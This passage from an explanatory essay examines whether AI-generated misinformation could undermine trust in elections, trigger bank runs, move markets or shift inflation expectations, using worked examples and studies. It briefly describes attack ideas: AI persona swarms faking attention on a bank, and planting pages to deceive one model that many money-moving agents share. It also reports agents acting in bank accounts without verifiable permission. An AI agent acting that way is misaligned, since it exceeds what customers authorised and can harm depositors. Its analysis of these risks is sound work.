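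People have tried to fabricate evidence of election fraud. In October 2024 a video appeared to show someone in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, tearing up postal votes for Trump. Local officials said within hours that the ballots were fake, and federal agencies blamed Russian operators. The video seems to have been staged with a person and props rather than made with AI, but the tools the Brennan Center tested could now produce something similar in seconds.

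Larry Norden, who runs the Brennan Center's elections programme, ranks AI low among the causes of distrust in elections. He says in Hendrix (2026), *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that most Americans used to assume their elections worked. He blames the change largely on conspiracy theories spread on social media and on a president who repeats falsehoods about elections. The federal government has also cut much of the help it gave local officials with security and accurate information, and many of those officials no longer trust it.

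Surveys that find people expect AI misinformation don't necessarily show that they distrust the vote count. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) reports a March 2026 Marist poll in which 85% of Americans expected AI-made political content to spread misinformation about the midterms. Someone can expect a campaign full of lies and still trust officials to count the votes. To find out whether AI was hurting trust in the count, pollsters would have to ask people about both AI misinformation and the count, then ask the same people again after the result.

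### Whether anyone refused a result because of AI

Refusals to accept a result are easier to observe than lost confidence, since losing candidates usually give their reasons in public and often in court. Such refusals are also too rare for any statistical study to isolate AI's part in them, so researchers have to judge each case on its own evidence.

The most serious recent American refusal to accept an election result took place before chatbots were in wide use. After the 2020 election Trump claimed that he had won, and as a president with a large following, he didn't need AI to persuade people that officials had cheated. His supporters lost dozens of lawsuits, and a crowd broke into the Capitol to stop Congress from confirming the result.

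Romania is the closest example of an election result being rejected because of AI. Its Constitutional Court annulled the election, but the judges' reasoning would have been much the same without any mention of AI. The ruling may matter more as an example to others. A losing candidate who wants a new election can now argue that hidden technology manipulated the voters, without having to claim that votes were miscounted. That argument is hard to prove or disprove, for the same reasons that researchers can't measure AI's effect on votes. Simion asked for a new election within days of losing in 2025, but his request failed.

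## Whether false stories can break banks and markets

A depositor who hears that her bank is failing may have only hours to find out whether it is true and could lose her savings if she waits, whereas a voter who hears that an election was stolen usually has weeks and loses little by waiting. The depositor may even withdraw from a bank she knows is sound if she thinks enough other customers are about to.

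### How a sound bank can fail

In 1983 the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig showed how such expectations could ruin a bank that had made no bad loans. Banks let customers withdraw their deposits at any time, but lend most of the money for years. This normally works because few people need their savings on any one day, though no bank can repay everybody at once.

Suppose a bank owes 100 depositors £1 each. It holds £20 in cash and has lent out the other £80. If it waits for its borrowers to repay, the loans bring in £88, enough to pay every depositor and leave £8 for the owners. If it has to sell the loans in a hurry, buyers offer only 70p for each £1 lent.

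The bank pays the first 20 withdrawals from its cash. To repay each £1 after that, it has to sell about £1.43 of loans, which would have brought in £1.57 if it had kept them, so it loses 57p each time. Its £8 cushion covers 14 such losses, so it can cope with 34 withdrawals in all.

| Early withdrawals | Loans sold | What the remaining loans bring in | What each person who waited gets |
|---|---|---|---|
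| 20 | None | £88 | £1 |
| 34 | £20 | £66 | £1 |
| 48 | £40 | £44 | 85p |
| 62 | £60 | £22 | 58p |
| 76 | £80 | Nothing | Nothing |

If all 100 depositors try to withdraw, the first 76 get their money and the last 24 get nothing. If depositors expect a run, they should therefore withdraw as early as they can, and the bank fails. If they expect one another to stay, staying is sensible and the bank survives.

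Even a weak expectation of a run can start one. Suppose withdrawing costs a depositor 2p in lost interest and trouble, and she thinks either nobody else will panic or 62 others will. If the 62 panic and she has left her money in, she loses 42p. She does better to withdraw whenever she puts the chance of a run above 2 in 42, or about 5%.

Diamond and Dybvig's model doesn't explain why people come to expect a run on one bank and not another. Other economists have argued that runs mostly start with bad news about the bank itself, and later models combine the two ideas. In the example, the bank could cope with 28 withdrawals if its loans were going to bring in £84, but only 20 if they were going to bring in £80, so the same rumour is more dangerous to a weaker bank. *Risky Tweets in Quiet Times* (Gam, Liu and Xu, 2026) cites a study of a large Greek bank in which about two thirds of withdrawals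 came from the bank's worsening condition and the rest from changes in what depositors expected other depositors to do.

### What deposit insurance changes

Now suppose the government promises every depositor her £1 whatever happens to the bank. She no longer loses 42p if the others run, so it isn't worth spending 2p to withdraw. The others can work this out too, so as long as people trust the promise, nobody runs and insuring a sound bank costs the government nothing.

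Most countries insure deposits only up to a limit, which is $250,000 per depositor at each bank in the United States and £120,000 in Britain. Partial cover can be enough to keep a run from breaking a bank. If 70 of the 100 depositors are fully insured and stay put, at most 30 will run, which is fewer than the 34 the bank can cope with. But if 40 have no insurance, a run could break it again.

A central bank can also help by lending to the bank, so that it doesn't have to sell its loans cheaply. With £20 in cash and an emergency loan of £80, the bank in the example could pay all 100 depositors at once, then repay the central bank as it collected the £88 from its borrowers.

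A limited deposit guarantee may not calm people. In 2007, Britain guaranteed only the first £2,000 of a deposit in full and 90% of the next £33,000. When the BBC reported that the lender Northern Rock had asked the Bank of England for emergency support, customers queued outside its branches for days. The queues ended after the government promised to cover all deposits at the bank.

Deposit insurance gives insured depositors little reason to care whether their bank takes foolish risks. It also makes their confidence depend on the government rather than the bank. A false story that the government could not honour its guarantee would be much harder to make convincing in a rich country that borrows in its own currency, but a small country with very large banks might be more exposed.

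### Twitter and the runs of March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank, in California, had little of this protection. Its customers were mostly technology start-ups and their investors, and more than 90% of its deposits were uninsured. It had also lost heavily on bonds when interest rates rose. On 8 March 2023 it announced a $1.8 billion loss and said it needed to raise money. Depositors then withdrew $42 billion in 24 hours, according to a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

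Many of these depositors had discussed the bank on Twitter. Cookson, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst*, collected about 5.4 million tweets about publicly traded American banks. Between 8 and 13 March, users posted 6,528 tweets about Silicon Valley Bank that contained words associated with a run, such as "withdraw". Investors, who tend to refer to a company by its ticker symbol, tweeted first. Far more tweets followed from people who used the bank's name, many of them apparently start-up founders with money in it.

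To explain why this might matter, the researchers use a simple measure of a bank's safety. Let A be what its assets would fetch today, I its insured deposits, U its uninsured deposits, and s the share of uninsured deposits that people withdraw. The measure is

(A − s × U − I) / I

and a negative value means the bank can't repay its insured depositors. Take a bank with assets of £95, £50 of insured deposits and £50 of uninsured ones. If half the uninsured money leaves, the measure is 0.4 and the insured depositors are safe. If all of it leaves, the measure is −0.1. The bank's losses are the same in both cases. Cookson and colleagues argue that social media raises s.

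Their results fit this. In the current version of the paper, banks that people were already discussing heavily on Twitter before the crisis lost 4.3 percentage points more of their stock-market value during the run than other banks did. Because these tweets came before the crisis, the panic can't have caused them. The heavily discussed banks also had larger deposit withdrawals that quarter, especially if they already had the usual weaknesses. However, they may have differed from other banks in ways the researchers couldn't measure, and stock prices reflect what investors feared rather than what depositors did.

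Cookson and colleagues also found that the number of tweets mattered, particularly when people retweeted them widely, but that a negative tone did not make the run worse, although an early draft had reported that it did. These results fit better with depositors watching one another than with tweets persuading people that a bank was bad. Each reader of a widely shared post about a bank, even a neutral one, learns that many other customers are now thinking about the bank, which brings that fact closer to common knowledge.

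This suggests an easier way to attack a bank than inventing a convincing lie. A swarm of AI personas could repost true but worrying facts about a bank until everybody seemed to be discussing it. Nobody has tested whether fake attention would have the same effect as real attention. The personas would also have to reach depositors with uninsured money in the bank.

The 2023 bank runs are weaker evidence about the effects of false stories, because the most important news was true. Silicon Valley Bank's losses were real, and its uninsured deposits were not safe.

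### Quiet years and false rumours

Gam and colleagues looked for the same pattern outside a crisis, in American banks between 2009 and 2022. They counted the tweets that mentioned each bank's parent company over six months and sorted the banks into three equal groups by that count. They measured how much money customers withdrew when profits were poor, focusing on "non-core" deposits, such as very large fixed-term deposits, which customers tend to move more readily than money in everyday accounts.

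These non-core deposits were 41% more sensitive to profits at banks with a medium amount of Twitter attention than at banks with little, and 74% more sensitive at banks with the most. If a little-discussed bank would lose £100 million in non-core deposits after a bad quarter, a much-discussed one would lose about £174 million after the same quarter. The difference appeared only when profits were worse than normal, and it was larger at banks with less cash and fewer easily sold assets to meet withdrawals. Here, attention had more than three times the effect of negative tone.

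Attention may just have helped people learn that profits were poor, but the pattern also held at banks that already published a lot about themselves, where tweets should have added less information. The researchers found it again when they compared banks that were similar in other respects, and after Twitter doubled its length limit for tweets in 2017, which increased discussion of banks that people had seldom mentioned. This evidence is weaker than a randomized experiment would provide, but it makes coincidence less likely.

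Core deposits, which include everyday accounts, didn't respond to Twitter attention. Deposit insurance and the nuisance of changing banks probably explain part of this. The result is reassuring about ordinary customers, but core deposits also include many business accounts with millions of uninsured dollars. Accounts like these emptied within hours at Silicon Valley Bank, so deposits that were stable through 14 quiet years may still be withdrawn in a panic.

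False rumours have started runs too. In 1973 some Japanese schoolgirls chatted on a train about whether a job at the Toyokawa Shinkin Bank would be risky. They seem to have meant the danger of robbery, but the story changed as people passed it on, and customers withdrew well over a billion yen from a healthy bank. In June 2014 anonymous emails and text messages told Bulgarians that their banks were unsafe, and customers of First Investment Bank withdrew about 800 million leva (€400 million) in a day. Another large Bulgarian bank had run into real trouble the week before, which made the messages easier to believe.

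Both banks survived with official support. Neither rumour took much skill to start, but AI would let an attacker write in any language, imitate a bank's own notices and answer worried customers one by one. Whether customers rush to withdraw their money would still depend mostly on how much they stand to lose and on what has just happened to other banks.

### A million pounds for ten

The most alarming estimate of what AI adds comes from a 2025 study by the British research company Say No to Disinfo and the communications firm Fenimore Harper. They showed 500 people in Britain AI-made false stories and memes about bank safety. According to Tech Monitor, 33.6% then said they were extremely likely to move their money, and 27.2% said they were somewhat likely.

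The researchers projected from these answers that 1,000 targeted adverts would lead at least 405 people to withdraw their money. At an average balance of £8,267, that comes to about £3.3 million, and they thought it could reach £10.7 million if people shared the stories. They estimated that every £10 spent on adverts could move up to £1 million.

British households keep nearly £2 trillion in banks. At that rate, £20 million of advertising, less than some companies spend promoting a new car, could move all of it. Many governments and criminals could afford that, so the estimate must be wrong.

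A survey makes people look at the story, while most people scroll past an advert. Saying one will move money is also much easier than moving it, especially for someone who has just seen a frightening story and has no other bank account. If only 1 in 100 people who come across the advert read it, and only 1 in 10 of the withdrawals implied by the survey take place, the 1,000 adverts would move about £3,300, not £3.3 million. These fractions are guesses, but the projection also relies on guesses, and changing them can alter the result a thousandfold. Some people would also say they were likely to move their money after reading any bad news about a bank, so researchers need a comparison group to measure how much the false stories added.

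The average balance of £8,267 is also fully insured at a British bank, so a customer with that much would lose nothing by staying, whatever the other customers did. Similar survey results from company treasurers with millions above the insurance limit would be more worrying.

Stated intentions could also understate the danger. People answered the survey alone, and some who said they would keep their money in the bank might withdraw it if they saw a queue outside the branch or a friend told them she had just emptied her account. A better test would track actual withdrawals after a false rumour spread outside a study, comparing customers who had seen it with similar customers who hadn't. Banks have the records to do this, though they may not want to publish the results.

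Researchers can't ethically start a run on a real bank, so some use simulations instead. Rajan and Ruaño (2026), in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, built a model in which depositors influence one another through a network based on Twitter activity in March 2023. *Bank Run, Interrupted* uses a language model to play depositors who see a viral panic post and then various replies from the bank. Simulations like these can suggest which reply a bank should try first, but they are poor evidence of how many real people would withdraw their money, because simulated depositors have no savings to lose.

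### Why share prices bounce back

False stories have moved stock markets several times, usually for a few minutes. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press news agency and announced that two explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by about 1%, which wiped about $136 billion off their value. The agency and the White House denied the story, and prices recovered within minutes.

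On 22 May 2023, an apparently AI-made picture showed smoke rising beside the Pentagon. Twitter accounts with paid verification badges spread it, including one posing as part of Bloomberg News. The S&P 500 fell by about 0.3% and, again, recovered within minutes. This may have been the first time an AI-made image moved the American stock market, but it had less effect than the earlier one-sentence post from a trusted account.

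Markets correct such mistakes quickly because traders can make money by doing so. Anyone who guessed that the 2013 tweet was false could buy shares and earn about 1% in a few minutes, and every purchase pushed prices back up. A depositor who recognises a false rumour gains nothing by keeping her money in the bank, and she loses money if too many others withdraw theirs.

A run also does damage that a correction can't undo. Suppose 62 people have withdrawn by the time the bank in the example proves the rumour false. It has already sold £60 of loans for £42, and the remaining 38 depositors must share £22.

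Hoaxes can do more harm to a single company. In August 2000 a fake press release said that the head of Emulex, a Californian maker of computer equipment, had resigned and that the company was restating its profits. Emulex's shares fell about 60% before the exchange halted trading. They recovered the same day, but people who had sold at the bottom did not get their money back. The man behind the hoax had bet that the shares would fall. AI now makes this kind of fraud easier to attempt.

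The largest swing began as a mistake. On 7 April 2025, with prices tumbling over Donald Trump's new tariffs, a false report spread that he was considering a 90-day pause. The S&P 500 jumped from a steep loss to a gain of more than 3%, then fell back when the White House called the report fake. It had far more effect than the Pentagon picture because traders were desperate for exactly that news and found it plausible. (Trump did announce a 90-day pause two days later.)

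A hoax about a bank's shares could be more serious than one about Emulex, because depositors can see the share price too. Suppose a fake report halves a bank's share price for 20 minutes. The shares may recover, but a company treasurer who saw the fall may already have moved her firm's money out of the bank.

### AI agents that move money

By autumn 2026 regulators had begun to worry about bank runs in which AI didn't have to persuade anybody. AI agents carry out tasks for their users, such as paying bills or comparing accounts. The IMF's *Containing Technology-Driven Bank Runs* (2024) had already described tools that could instantly move deposits between banks based on each bank's interest rate or apparent safety.

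Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned in a speech on 16 November that AI agents might notice signs of strain at a bank and move deposits automatically, leaving banks and regulators less time to respond. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports that, according to Barr, large banks had already found agents trying to act in customers' accounts without verifiable permission. He wanted agents to get explicit consent for particular actions and to work within technical limits, according to *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提* (2026) in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞.

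Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, had described a different danger in September. American bank accounts pay about 0.1% interest on average, while other accounts pay 3% to 5%. Moving $10,000 from 0.1% to 4% would earn a household an extra $390 a year. *“AI代理时代”的银行危机*, a Chinese financial news report by 华尔街见闻, explains that if every household had an AI agent that looked for the best rate, banks could lose many of the low-interest deposits they use to make loans.

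Slok's households don't believe anything false or fear that a bank will fail. They are now following advice that financial advisers have long given. Banks could keep the money by paying more interest, which would reduce their profits and might make loans more expensive. That could hurt banks badly if it happened quickly, but it has little to do with shared narratives.

Barr's warning describes something closer to a run, although it too differs from persuasion. A frightened person may ring the bank or ask a friend before withdrawing money. PYMNTS's *The Next Bank Run May Start With an AI Hack* points out that an automated system may just carry out its instructions. Agents might also all act at once. Suppose 40 of the example bank's 100 depositors are uninsured and use AI agents, and a false report gives each agent a 25% chance of withdrawing. If the agents decide independently, about 10 will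 withdraw, and there is practically no chance that more than 34 will. If all 40 run on the same model and always reach the same decision, the average is still 10, but there is a 25% chance that all 40 withdraw, which is more than the bank can cope with.

An attacker would then need to deceive only one model, perhaps by planting pages for it to find, much as the Pravda network publishes text for chatbots. Barr similarly argued that if traders relied on a few AI models trained on overlapping data, a shared flaw or manipulated information could lead them all to make the same mistake. He added that few firms yet let generative AI trade on its own.

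Banking experts interviewed for *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) thought technical obstacles and customers' inertia would prevent Meta's Muse or any other agent from emptying the banks soon. Inertia has so far kept many customers from spending half an hour opening another account that pays more interest. Agents could weaken that inertia by doing the work, but customers would first have to set them up and trust them with their savings.

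Banks can also keep agents out. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* (2026) reports that American banks were blocking outside agents, even when customers had shared their login details, and were considering connections that would let agents read accounts but not move money. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that regulators were asking banks whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems, and that European regulators were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans.

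Agents might even prevent some runs. A well-designed agent would leave a fully insured $40,000 deposit where it is, despite a rumour that might frighten its owner. It could also divide $1 million among four banks so that all of it was insured, which would leave fewer people with a reason to run. Much depends on whether developers instruct agents to seek the highest return, avoid every possible loss, or check a report before acting on it.

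### Whether slower beliefs could shift

Banks fail quickly, but some economic beliefs, such as expectations about inflation, change over months or years. The Nobel-winning economist Robert Shiller argued in *Narrative Economics*, a 2017 lecture and a 2019 book, that popular stories help cause booms and slumps. His examples include enthusiasm for Bitcoin and the story that the economist Arthur Laffer drew a curve on a napkin to show that lower tax rates could raise more revenue.

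Shiller thinks stories spread like diseases and borrows a model from epidemiology. Let c be the number of people each teller tells in a week, S the share of the population who haven't heard the story, and r the share of tellers who lose interest each week. The number of tellers grows as long as c × S is greater than r. If each teller tells two people a week and half of tellers lose interest each week, the story keeps gaining tellers until only a quarter of people haven't heard it. AI could raise c by producing a version for each audience, or lower r by keeping the story fresh.

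But the model describes who repeats a story, not who believes it or changes what they buy. Critics also object that Shiller relies heavily on how often phrases appeared in books and newspapers. People may talk about hard times because the economy is shrinking, so a rise in such talk doesn't show that the talk caused anything. Shiller himself accepted that cause and effect are hard to separate here. Influential stories are also much easier to identify after a boom than beforehand. Michael Roos and Matthias Reccius point out that economists who study narratives don't share a definition of one.

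Experiments give firmer evidence that information can change what people expect. Olivier Coibion, Yuriy Gorodnichenko and Michael Weber gave thousands of Americans different information about inflation. Telling people the Federal Reserve's inflation target in a single sentence changed their forecasts about as much as having them read the full statement from a Fed policy meeting, while a newspaper article about the meeting had half the effect. A false sentence from a source people trusted could probably change forecasts too.

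Expecting higher prices can help to raise them, because workers ask for more pay and shops charge more in advance. Whether inflation then keeps rising depends on how strong this effect is. Suppose inflation is normally 2%, and each extra point that people expect adds 0.3 points to actual inflation. If a false story convinces everyone that prices will rise by 10%, inflation reaches 4.4%, which is unpleasant but well below what people expected. If they expect 4.4% the following year, they get about 2.7%, and the year after that about 2.2%. The false belief fades because shoppers keep seeing prices that contradict it. It would grow only if each extra point of expected inflation added more than one point to actual inflation, and central banks can raise interest rates to prevent that.

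A currency is more vulnerable when a government has promised to exchange it at a fixed rate, because the central bank is then much like the bank in the example. It has limited foreign money to pay out, and whoever sells first gets the full price. In 1997 traders bet that Thailand could not keep the baht at about 25 to the dollar. The central bank used up most of its available reserves defending that rate before it gave up in July, and within six months the baht had lost about half its value.

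Thailand's banks and companies had borrowed heavily in dollars, so the traders didn't need a false story to bet against its currency. Professional speculators constantly look for fixed exchange rates that governments can barely afford to defend, because they can make fortunes by betting against them. An AI-made rumour might bring such a crisis forward by a few weeks, but the currencies it could bring down are mostly ones that well-informed people already have good reason to sell.
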